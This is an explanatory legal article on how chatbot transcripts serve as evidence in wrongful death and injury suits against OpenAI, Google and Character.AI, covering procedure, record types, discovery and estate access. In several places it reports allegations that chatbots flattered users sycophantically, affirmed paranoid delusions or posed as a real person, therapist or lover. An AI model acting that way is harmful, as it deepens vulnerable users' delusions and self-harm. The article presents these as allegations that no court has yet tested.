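# Chat Transcripts as Evidence in Wrongful Death and Product Liability Suits Against AI Companies

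## The lawsuits and how a case proceeds

Since 2024, families and injured users have sued the makers of AI chatbots in US courts, alleging that conversations with the software contributed to suicides, killings, delusions and other injuries. The defendants include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI. In many of these suits the main evidence is a transcript, the readable text of the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, in order. How much a transcript counts for in court, even when an excerpt looks conclusive, depends on what the plaintiffs have to prove and what stage the case has reached. Most of these cases are still at an early stage.

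The suits concern two kinds of product. Companion chatbots, like those on Character.AI, are built to act as a character, friend or partner. Assistant chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are general-purpose tools that people also use for homework, search and writing. The litigation began with companion chatbots and has since moved mostly to assistants. The difference affects how lawyers present a transcript, because companion chatbots are meant to be warm, whereas lawyers suing over an assistant tend to describe warmth as something the company chose to add to a tool.

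### Who sues, and on what ground

When a user has died, the relatives usually bring two claims together. A wrongful death claim covers the relatives' own losses from the death. A survival action is a claim the dead person could have brought, which the estate or a successor carries on. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which joined twelve ChatGPT cases, lists Jennifer Fox as suing OpenAI both "individually" and as "successor-in-interest" to Joseph Ceccanti, who died at 48. She can therefore claim for her own losses and pursue the claims he could have brought. Messages from the weeks before a death can matter to the survival action in their own right, because they may record harm the user was already suffering. Users who survived, such as Allan Brooks and Hannah Madden, sue for their own injuries.

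These labels determine who may recover and for which losses. Most plaintiffs plead both strict liability and negligence as grounds for making the company pay. Strict liability applies to a defective product even without proof that the maker was careless, while negligence covers harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) is typical. Its cover lists strict liability for a design defect (a flaw in how a product was designed, present in every unit) and for failure to warn (not telling users of a risk the maker knew or should have known), and then lists both again as negligence. It also lists three other claims, including one under California's Unfair Competition Law. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over the death of a 16-year-old, rests on the same doctrines. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026)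 describes them as familiar law that the plaintiffs want to apply to a new situation.

The two grounds call for different evidence, so pleading both is not redundant. A strict liability claim concerns the product, and a transcript at least shows how the product behaved with one user. A negligence claim concerns the company's conduct: what its staff tested, what they knew and what they did about it. Very little of that will appear in a user's chat window. Some plaintiffs also plead negligence per se, in which the breach of a statute counts as a lack of reasonable care. Four of the first eight ChatGPT cases use it, according to a plaintiffs' motion summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which warns that such motions are inherently partisan.

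### What a transcript counts as at each stage

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs set out their factual claims and the law they rely on. Chat quotations often take up much of it. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23 in mid-2025, quoted directly from months of his conversations with ChatGPT, according to a legal alert from the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). At this stage the quotations are allegations. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose them, no witness has vouched for them under oath, and the company has yet to answer. They may be accurate word for word, but no court has found that they are. A complaint can also draw on a partial record. The bank acting for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, referred to conversations "posted to social media" in a passage quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

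The defendant usually starts by filing a motion to dismiss, which argues that the law gives no remedy even if the alleged facts are true. In California state courts, this is called a demurrer. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans. When ruling on such a motion, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, including any quoted chats, but they remain allegations.

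A judge who lets a chatbot case go ahead has not found that the chats ran as the complaint quotes them, or that they harmed anyone. The same limit applied in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, a tentative San Diego ruling on the Uber app. McLaughlin (2023) overruled Uber's demurrer because the plaintiffs had alleged that the app is a "product" and the judge had to accept this. Whether they could support it with evidence was a matter for summary judgment or trial. McLaughlin also notes that written decisions of California trial courts set no precedent, a caution that applies to every state trial ruling mentioned here.

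If the claim survives, discovery follows, in which each side must give the other relevant documents, data and testimony. Some discovery can start earlier, as it did in the ChatGPT cases. Both sides now hold the transcript. The plaintiffs can ask for the server log, the company's own record of a conversation, which can hold data the user never sees. The defendants can ask for the chats that the complaint left out. Much of this material may stay out of public view under a protective order, a court order limiting who may see or use material produced in discovery. Access to these records is a grievance for families. Megan Garcia, who brought the first of the Character.AI suits and was still in litigation with the company, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025 that no parent should hear that a child's last thoughts and words "belong to a corporation" (Garcia, 2025).

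After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial because the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. This is the first point at which the parties must support their allegations with evidence. A transcript can serve as evidence if someone can show that it is what it appears to be. The judge does not weigh it, and if reasonable jurors could read the conversation in more than one way, the question goes to trial.

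At trial, the judge decides which parts of a transcript the jury may see, and the jury decides what those parts prove. The plaintiffs have to persuade the jury that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. The content of a chat becomes an established fact between the parties only through a verdict or, in a trial without a jury, the judge's findings. If the case settles before then, nobody makes that finding, and the chats remain allegations in the complaint.

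### The suits against Character.AI and Google

The table lists the main private suits in order of filing. "JCCP No. 5431" is a coordinated proceeding, in which one judge handles related California cases together.

| Suit | Filed | Court | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Federal, Middle District of Florida | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; reported settlement of family cases in January 2026 |
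| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | In JCCP No. 5431 |
| Seven suits against OpenAI (*Shamblin*, *Lacey*, *Enneking*, *Fox*, *Brooks*, *Madden*, *Irwin*) | November 2025 | Los Angeles and San Francisco Superior Courts | In JCCP No. 5431 |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* (estate of Suzanne Adams) | December 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | In JCCP No. 5431 |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* (estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg) | December 2025 | Federal, Northern District of California | Judge refused to dismiss or stay, April 2026 |
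| *Gavalas v. Google* | March 2026 | Federal, Northern District of California | Early stage as of April 2026 |
| *Gates*, *Works*, *Hill* and *Habib v. OpenAI* | October 2026 | San Francisco Superior Court | Lawyers expect them to join JCCP No. 5431 |
| *Emma v. Google* | November 2026 | Santa Clara County Superior Court | Moved to federal court |

Garcia sued after her son, Sewell Setzer, died in February 2024. Her lawyers call the case the first wrongful death suit in the country against an AI company. She alleged that Character.AI had programmed its chatbots to pose as a real person, a psychotherapist and a lover, and that her son took his life moments after a last exchange with a chatbot imitating a "Game of Thrones" character. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) reports these allegations and the companies' reply that the chatbot's output was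 protected speech. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue, including the wrongful death claim and a claim under Florida's law on deceptive trade practices. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She also addressed whether the app is a product and whether its output is speech, and other litigants now cite the ruling on both points. She ruled only on the allegations, however, and as late as September 2025 the parties were arguing over whether the Florida court had jurisdiction over Noam Shazeer, one of Character.AI's founders.

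In January 2026, before any jury had read the chats, Google and Character.AI settled multiple lawsuits with families whose children had died by suicide or suffered psychological harm. Fortune (2026), which misprints Character.AI's name as "Companion.AI", reported that the parties had settled in principle and that the filings contained no admission of liability. Neither side in later cases can infer much from these settlements, because companies settle both strong and weak cases, and a settlement without an admission leaves open what the transcripts would have proved.

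By then lawyers were turning to assistant chatbots, and Google was soon sued over Gemini. On March 4, 2026, Joel Gavalas brought wrongful death and product liability claims over the suicide of his 36-year-old son Jonathan, alleging that Gemini had drawn Jonathan into an escalating series of delusions, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. It appears to be the first wrongful death suit over Gemini. Google responded that Gemini had made clear to Jonathan that it was AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Both sides are making claims about a transcript that no court has yet examined. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* reports that, as of April 2026, Google had not filed an answer or motion and the first case management conference was due on June 2.

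In a second Gemini suit, which does not involve a death, the parents of a 13-year-old called Emma in the complaint sued Google on November 4, 2026. They allege that months of conversation with the chatbot on a school-issued laptop had brought her close to suicide. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), an account by the lawyers who brought the case, lists claims that include design defect, failure to warn and negligence, as well as a claim under a California statute on companion chatbots that took effect in 2026. Most people would call Gemini an assistant, so with the last claim the parents are pressing a court to decide whether an assistant can become a companion through the way it talks. The case began in state court, and Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that it was removed to federal court.

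### The suits against OpenAI and JCCP No. 5431

The largest group of cases concerns ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. In November, lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits. Four concern the deaths of Shamblin, Ceccanti, Amaurie Lacey (17) and Joshua Enneking (26). The other three come from users who survived. In December, the bank acting for Adams's estate filed its own suit.

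The lawyers who filed the November suits then asked for one judge to handle those seven cases and the Raines' together. They argued in their petition, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's order, that the cases involve the same defendants and the same version of the same product. The common allegations are about design: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, round-the-clock availability, and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or safety. The lawyers also predicted that OpenAI would raise the same defenses in every case, and warned that separate courts might reach inconsistent rulings in an area of law with hardly any appellate decisions.

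Judge Stephen Murphy heard the petition on January 30, 2026 and granted it on February 3. By then more plaintiffs had given notice of their cases, and the order covers twelve cases: five each from Los Angeles and San Francisco counties and one each from San Diego and Alameda counties. He left out a thirteenth, *Knowlton v. OpenAI*, because the court saw no sign that anyone had given proper notice of it, though the parties could raise it again.

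OpenAI filed a brief in support of coordination, and two plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and the bank, opposed it. The order does not include their reasons, but coordination delayed a family that had sued early, because Murphy stayed all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. During the stay, nobody could file discovery motions or continue challenges to the complaints. The parties' only remaining duty was to keep discussing existing discovery disputes in good faith. OpenAI's own motion for a stay was on the calendar for February 19, but Murphy struck it as moot because the cases were already stayed.

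The cases are coordinated, which is a looser arrangement than the "consolidation" news reports often describe. One judge manages them and can decide shared questions once, but each suit keeps its own plaintiffs and facts. Every family can use evidence about how OpenAI designed and tested a model, while a transcript is mostly useful to the family it belongs to. Even after a finding that the design was defective, each family would still have to prove from its own record what the chatbot wrote and what resulted.

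Judge Ethan Schulman now presides. At a hearing on July 24, 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers told him that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that Schulman had begun to plan for litigation that could last years. Early in August he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four co-lead counsel, a liaison counsel and a steering committee of six. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) adds that he warned the lawyers to avoid duplicated work and said he would restructure the team if they could not cooperate. A trial looks some way off.

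Meanwhile, in June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a California state court over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). Plaintiffs filed thirteen complaints against OpenAI on October 13 and 14: four private injury suits in San Francisco, a proposed class action over children's data, and eight suits by state attorneys general (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California's attorney general sued the company in November (KSBY, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

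Among the private suits from October, *Habib* concerns the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say in their suits that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them with psychosis from which they are now recovering. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) expect all three cases to join JCCP No. 5431. Families already argue from transcripts in public. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on December 1, the father in *Habib* said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Both sides can easily check that count once they have the full record, but a jury can't determine from it whether the repetition harmed the boy.

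The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits on the same date. The article closely follows KQED's, so it is weak support for an exact figure, but 33 is roughly consistent with the two dozen suits in July plus the filings since.

### The federal case over the Soelberg killing

One ChatGPT death case is outside the coordinated proceeding but arises from the same events as a case inside it. On August 5, 2025, in Greenwich, Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates allege that hundreds of hours of conversation with GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, confirmed his belief that people close to him were spying on him and meant to kill him. Adams's estate sued in state court. Soelberg's estate, through its administrator Emily Lyons, sued in federal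 court in San Francisco on December 29, 2025. The claims have the same names in both suits: strict liability, negligence, unfair competition, wrongful death and survival.

OpenAI asked the federal judge in March 2026 to dismiss or pause the Lyons case, according to the case timeline in Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. The company relied on the Colorado River doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court case, which lets a federal court defer to a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he faulted OpenAI for suggesting that the doctrine requires federal courts to defer. He noted that duplicate proceedings are common and that federal courts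 regularly handle product liability and negligence claims.

Seeborg's reasoning is relevant to the transcripts, although he did not rule on whether ChatGPT's replies harmed anyone. He wrote that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that led to Adams's death is a separate question from whether it encouraged them in a way that led to Soelberg's suicide. A failure to warn claim depends on which risk the company knew or should have known about, and Courthouse News quotes him as saying that the risk of violence towards Adams may not be the same as the risk of Soelberg harming himself. If both cases reach trial, one jury could read Soelberg's chats for signs of danger to his mother while another reads the same chats for signs of danger to him, and they could reach different conclusions without either jury misreading the messages.

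## What a chat record contains and how it is obtained

A single conversation can exist in several versions. A family may find it on a phone, download a fuller copy from the account and, much later, receive the company's own record in discovery. These versions usually contain the same words but differ in what they record about when the user sent each message, which model answered, and what instructions and stored facts the model had.

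### What each version holds

A phone shows a conversation roughly as the user last saw it. This version is the easiest to read but contains the least information. Chat apps often show no exact times, so messages sent three weeks apart can look the same as messages sent two minutes apart. If the user edited a message, the screen shows the newer wording, sometimes with an arrow leading back to the older one. The chat list leaves out deleted chats and ChatGPT's temporary chats.

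An account export is a copy of the user's data that the company prepares on request. ChatGPT's exports have typically contained a readable page and a structured file for software. The structured file records the time and author of each message and usually the model that produced each reply. It also stores the conversation as a branching tree. When the user edits a question or asks for another answer, the file keeps both the old branch and the new one. A lawyer who prints only the readable page may miss the old branch.

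The server log may also hold the system instructions (text the company puts in front of a conversation to steer the model), the memories the model received from earlier chats, moderation scores and human reviewers' notes. Companies differ in what they keep and for how long, and "the log" is probably several databases. Two ChatGPT users alleged in September 2026 that "strangers" at other firms review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If they are right, a reviewer's note on a particular chat could be in a contractor's files.

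An invented exchange illustrates the differences. Nora, who grows herbs on her balcony, asks a chatbot whether her basil is dying and gets a vague answer. She edits the question to add that the leaves are yellow and that she waters the plant every day. The chatbot replies that she is probably overwatering it, that she is right to be careful after losing three plants last year, and that she is a wonderful gardener.

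| Item | Phone | Account export | Server log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited question and its reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original question and its reply | Perhaps, behind an arrow | Yes, on a separate branch | Yes |
| Times | Often missing | 9:14 and 9:16 p.m. | 9:14 and 9:16 p.m. |
| Model | A general name, if any | The model's name | The exact version |
| Stored memory | Only in the settings, if it is still there | Perhaps | "Lost three plants last year", as the model received it |
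| System instructions | No | Usually only what Nora wrote herself | The company's instruction to be warm and encouraging |
| Moderation score | No | No | Close to zero for self-harm, despite the word "dying" |
| Human review | No | No | No note, because nobody reviewed the chat |

Someone who reads the chat only on the phone might think the chatbot made up the remark about three plants. The server log shows that it came from a stored memory. The compliment could have come from the model's training, the company's instruction to be encouraging, or a setting in which Nora herself asked for encouragement. A lawyer who argues that the company designed its product to flatter people needs to know which, and the transcript alone doesn't show that. The moderation score records only the software's estimate and doesn't show whether anyone at the company knew of it.

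### Why rerunning the prompts does not recover the replies

Typing the user's messages in again will not recover a missing record, because it produces a new conversation. A language model writes a reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks one, normally with some randomness. Suppose a reply is 200 tokens long and the model has a 90% chance of repeating its original choice at each step. The chance of getting the same reply is 0.9 to the power of 200, or less than one in a billion. Real probabilities vary from step to step, and a differently worded reply may mean the same thing, but one different word early in a reply changes the probabilities for everything after it.

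The inputs will also have changed. Nora's chatbot would not mention three lost plants to someone who typed her question into a new account. A model can also change while keeping the same name. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, then withdrew it within days, and the product was called GPT-4o throughout. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the public can no longer repeat those conversations there.

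Reruns can still provide evidence of how the product tends to behave. If the company has kept the model and the complete input, an expert could run the same prompt a thousand times and count how often the model gives a dangerous reply. But the parties need a record made at the time to show what a particular user read.

### The phone and the account

Most families start with a device, because they can read an unlocked phone without anyone's permission. Matthew Raine found his son's conversations on the boy's phone. Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* reports that the journalist Laura Reiley also discovered, after her daughter's death in February 2025, that her daughter had discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT.

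A family can lose this kind of access if the company closes the account, because the app mostly displays what is on the company's servers. A relative who types a question into the old conversation adds to the record and may also change the stored memories. It is safer to photograph the screen and leave the phone alone until an examiner can copy it. The rules of evidence govern how a family then proves that the copy is genuine.

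An export is better, but getting one requires logging in and, usually, opening the email account to which the company sends the link. An export also covers only one account. OpenAI has said that it banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, and that she then set up another, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). A complete export from either account could still leave out months of conversation.

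### Requests by an estate

If the phone is locked, the estate can ask the company for the chat record. Nearly every US state has adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (RUFADAA), a 2015 model law on what happens to a person's online accounts after death or incapacity. Under the act, a choice the user made in the company's online tool comes first, then a will or similar document, and then the company's terms of service.

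Under the model law, the company has to disclose the contents of communications only if the user consented or a court directs it. The estate can generally get other digital assets, including a list of who communicated and when, unless the user objected. The estate's representative sends a written request with a death certificate and proof of appointment, and the company can insist on a court finding that disclosure would be lawful. The company does not have to disclose anything the user had deleted.

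These rules suit an older person with a will better than the teenagers and young adults in many of these cases. Few people that age make a will, and minors generally can't make a valid one, so an estate that wants the contents will often need a court order. It is also unclear whether typing to a chatbot is a "communication" under the model law, whose drafters had email and similar services in mind. If it isn't, a chat is just another digital asset, and the estate has a stronger claim to it.

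In addition to the state rules, the federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids certain providers from disclosing the contents of their users' communications. The most relevant exception here allows disclosure with the lawful consent of the sender or the intended recipient. The Act has no exception for civil litigants, and courts have generally refused to let them obtain these contents by subpoenaing the provider.

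In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that an estate's personal representatives could lawfully consent to the disclosure of a dead man's emails, even though he had left no instructions. John Ajemian had died in a bicycle accident without a will, and his brother and sister, as personal representatives, asked Yahoo for his emails. Yahoo gave them basic account information but withheld the contents, arguing that only the account holder could have consented. The court reasoned that representatives routinely make decisions about a dead person's property, and it saw no sign that Congress had meant to prevent them from making this one.

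However, the ruling did not give the siblings the emails. The Act says that a provider *may* disclose with consent, so consent allows disclosure but does not require it. Yahoo also relied on its terms of service, and the court sent that question back to the lower court. The decision binds only courts in Massachusetts. It mainly helps a family suing a chatbot company by making it harder for the company to claim that federal law forbids it to give a dead user's chats to the user's estate, though the company may have other reasons to refuse.

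The Act may not even apply to a chatbot company. Congress wrote it for businesses that carry messages between people or store files for customers. A chatbot company's own software receives the message and writes the answer, so a court could treat the company as the intended recipient, whose own consent is enough to permit disclosure. The Act also protects content held by a storage service only if the provider has no authority to read it for purposes other than providing the service. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists improving its services and conducting research among its purposes for using personal data. On the other hand, a user who confides in ChatGPT is sending private text through an online service, and may well expect the law to protect it like an email.

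The Canadian Press reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal court in San Francisco, found on December 3, 2026 that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The finding came in the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where OpenAI was trying to keep the shooter's chats sealed. OpenAI had to justify the sealing, so the judge could reject its argument without deciding that the Act never covers a chatbot. Another court may ask for a fuller argument and reach a different answer.

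OpenAI's reliance on user privacy is somewhat at odds with its position in another case. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit because the plaintiff had accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties. A family could cite that argument as evidence of consent under the Act. Its force would be limited, because agreeing to some disclosures in a privacy policy does not mean agreeing to let a stranger read every conversation.

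### The dispute over Soelberg's chats

Suzanne Adams's estate alleges in its complaint that OpenAI declined to provide the complete history of her son's conversations, according to Fortune (2025) and Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). The publicly available chats contain no specific conversation about him killing himself or his mother, according to Fortune.

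The missing chats could help either side. They might include replies urging Soelberg to see a doctor, or something much worse than what he chose to post online. Nobody can tell which from OpenAI's alleged refusal to release them, because a company with harmless logs could also have legal reasons to withhold them.

Asking informally was also harder for the estate because Adams was the victim and the account belonged to her son, Soelberg. Her representatives could not use *Ajemian* to consent on his behalf, and RUFADAA gave them no claim to his data. Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's estate, is in a better position because she can argue that she acts with his legal rights. Until a court orders production, the two estates might therefore have quite different access to the same conversations.

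A published policy might have avoided some of this. Google, Apple and Facebook let users name someone who can deal with their account after death, the kind of choice to which RUFADAA gives priority. Ars Technica reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had no policy on what happens to a user's data after death, and that it could keep all but temporary chats indefinitely unless somebody deleted them. Without a tool or a policy, families depend on the company's discretion or a judge. Reiley has gone further, asking that OpenAI let researchers study the conversations of users who have died. According to Giacomazzo, the company responded that it continues to strengthen its safeguards with clinicians.

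### Discovery from the company

Once the company is a party to a lawsuit, the plaintiffs no longer depend on it to hand over chats voluntarily, and a user's estate can consent in writing to meet any objection under the Stored Communications Act. A judge who sees an emergency may order the company to produce the chats quickly. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI only days to hand an alleged stalker's chats to lawyers for the woman suing the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Production ordinarily takes months or longer, and the stay in the coordinated ChatGPT cases delayed discovery motions for a time.

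Lawyers who ask for "the chats" may receive a readable transcript and little else. To get what was in Nora's server log, they would have to ask for the structured data (including earlier branches), the exact model version, the system instructions in force on each date, the memories, the moderation scores, any review notes and any action taken on the account. They should also ask about other accounts. Some of these items have technical names that only the company knows, so plaintiffs may first have to question a witness about what exists.

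Under federal rules, a company chooses someone to testify on its behalf and has to prepare that person, but the preparation can fall short. In the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found in March 2026 that the company's witness "was not sufficiently or properly prepared", as quoted in *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). She added that the objections and the resulting answers had frustrated a fair examination.

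OpenAI has also argued that its logs are hard to search. In a brief in the same litigation, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses conversations before moving them to long-term offline storage, which leaves only limited details, such as the creation date, searchable. It said it would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentions a given phrase. In a July 2026 sanctions motion, the newspapers accused OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports.

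Whoever is right, the argument is much weaker against a family. The newspapers wanted to search the conversations of hundreds of millions of people for their articles. A family wants the chats from one account, which it can usually identify by an email address or phone number, and the app retrieves a user's saved chats in seconds. Deleted chats and older review notes could take more work to retrieve.

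Regulators can also seek documents from AI companies. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the company has asked a B.C. court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Even if the commissioner wins, families will not automatically get access to the documents.

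### Keeping the record from disappearing

These routes work only if the data still exists. A party must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. Lawyers therefore write to the company early, naming the account and asking the company to suspend deletion. Speed matters most for temporary chats, which OpenAI ordinarily kept for 30 days (Willison, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*), so a family that takes six weeks to unlock a phone may be too late to save them.

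A party that loses data does not automatically lose the case. Under the federal rule on electronic evidence, a court first asks whether the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the data and whether it can be replaced from another source. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm. Severe penalties, such as telling jurors that they may assume the lost data was unfavorable to the party that lost it, require a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Routine deletion before the company had any reason to expect a claim would rarely meet that test. The duty to preserve evidence also applies to families, who must not wipe the phone or delete material from the account.

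Bankruptcy adds another risk. Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 protection on October 12, 2026, and proposed to sell or license substantially all of its assets free of existing claims, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Those assets included users' private conversations, according to Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026). State attorneys general asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it, and an official of the Justice Department's bankruptcy program appointed a privacy ombudsman. On December 2 the company named a winning bidder for its consumer platform, including its AI models. The bid was over $32 million, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

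A bankruptcy filing also pauses most suits against the company, along with the usual discovery. Anyone with a claim against Character.AI would want the bankruptcy court to decide who must keep the server logs after the sale, and for how long. Privacy advocates may be asking the same court to have some of that data destroyed. The decision no longer affects Megan Garcia's case, which the parties settled and the court dismissed in October 2026. But Jones points out that nobody has publicly established whether the company still has the chats of Garcia's son, or whether it trained models on them.

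### The log orders in the New York copyright cases

The largest disputes over chat logs so far have come from copyright suits, not wrongful death suits. The New York Times and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI in New York, and they want the logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary chats. Law360 (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place that June over OpenAI's privacy objections. The duty to keep new logs on this scale ended in late September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved.

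The parties next disputed how much OpenAI should hand over. The publishers first suggested a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI understood that the parties would search this sample for relevant conversations, but the publishers wanted all of it. OpenAI cited the publishers' estimate that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations had some particular connection to their works, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million.

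In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after de-identifying it, which means removing names, contact details and similar identifiers. Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026. He accepted that the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification and the protective order together protected users well enough. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, he distinguished an earlier wiretap case because ChatGPT users give their words to OpenAI voluntarily, whereas the speakers in that case did not know anyone was recording them. He also found that the court did not have to choose the least intrusive method.

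OpenAI had real grounds for its privacy concern. It noted in its brief that de-identification does not remove private facts that name no one, such as medical or financial details. It also noted that in 2006 reporters identified an AOL customer from supposedly anonymous searches. Long, intimate conversations like those in the death cases would probably be even easier to trace.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They date from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as "recently discovered", which should make any plaintiff cautious about a first assurance that a search is complete.

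The orders cover many conversations but are unlikely to help a family obtain one person's chats. According to Anderson Kill, the first sample covers consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes deleted and temporary ones. Raine, Shamblin and Soelberg all died in 2025, so their last conversations cannot be in it. If "tens of billions" means at least ten billion, an older conversation had at most about a one in 500 chance of being selected. Even if the sample includes one, the user's name has been removed, and the protective order bars the publishers' lawyers from giving the conversation to a family.

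The preservation order, issued in a copyright case, required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted between May and September 2025. A conversation that a user erased in July 2025 may therefore still exist. Several of the deaths in the ChatGPT suits fall in that period. The family would have to request the chats in its own suit, and OpenAI could object that it saved the data for another purpose, but they may be worth requesting even if the user deleted them.

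The rulings also help families. If a court can order a company to disclose millions of conversations of people who have no part in a case, it is hard to see why privacy should prevent disclosure of one user's chats to that user's own estate. The rulings come from a federal trial court in New York, so they do not bind the California state court hearing the coordinated ChatGPT cases. They also offer weaker support to a plaintiff like Adams's estate, which wants someone else's conversations, although those conversations are at the center of its claim.

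### Protective orders and sealing

Once the company produces a log, a protective order may limit what the family can do with it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that the order in that suit bars people with access from disclosing the material without permission or using it commercially. Judges grant such orders fairly readily. Under a similar order, a mother may be able to read her son's server log with her lawyer but not show it to a journalist, even if she remains free to talk about the messages she found on his phone.

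Sealing applies to documents filed with the court. The public has a presumptive right to see these, so anyone who wants them sealed must justify it. When OpenAI answered the Raine complaint in November 2025, it filed the chat transcripts under seal and said it wanted to limit how much sensitive material became public. Sealing can spare a family pain, but it also means the public can read the excerpts in the complaint without the surrounding conversations.

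Corley's ruling in the Tumbler Ridge cases shows how hard it can be to keep chats sealed once they matter to the outcome. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked to keep all of the shooter's logs secret, citing Canadian privacy law, a continuing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act. The Canadian Press reports that the judge called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already described many of the conversations. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley ordered most of the material released on December 8. Conversations about weapons and explosives will be withheld until the parties propose a narrower way to file them under seal.

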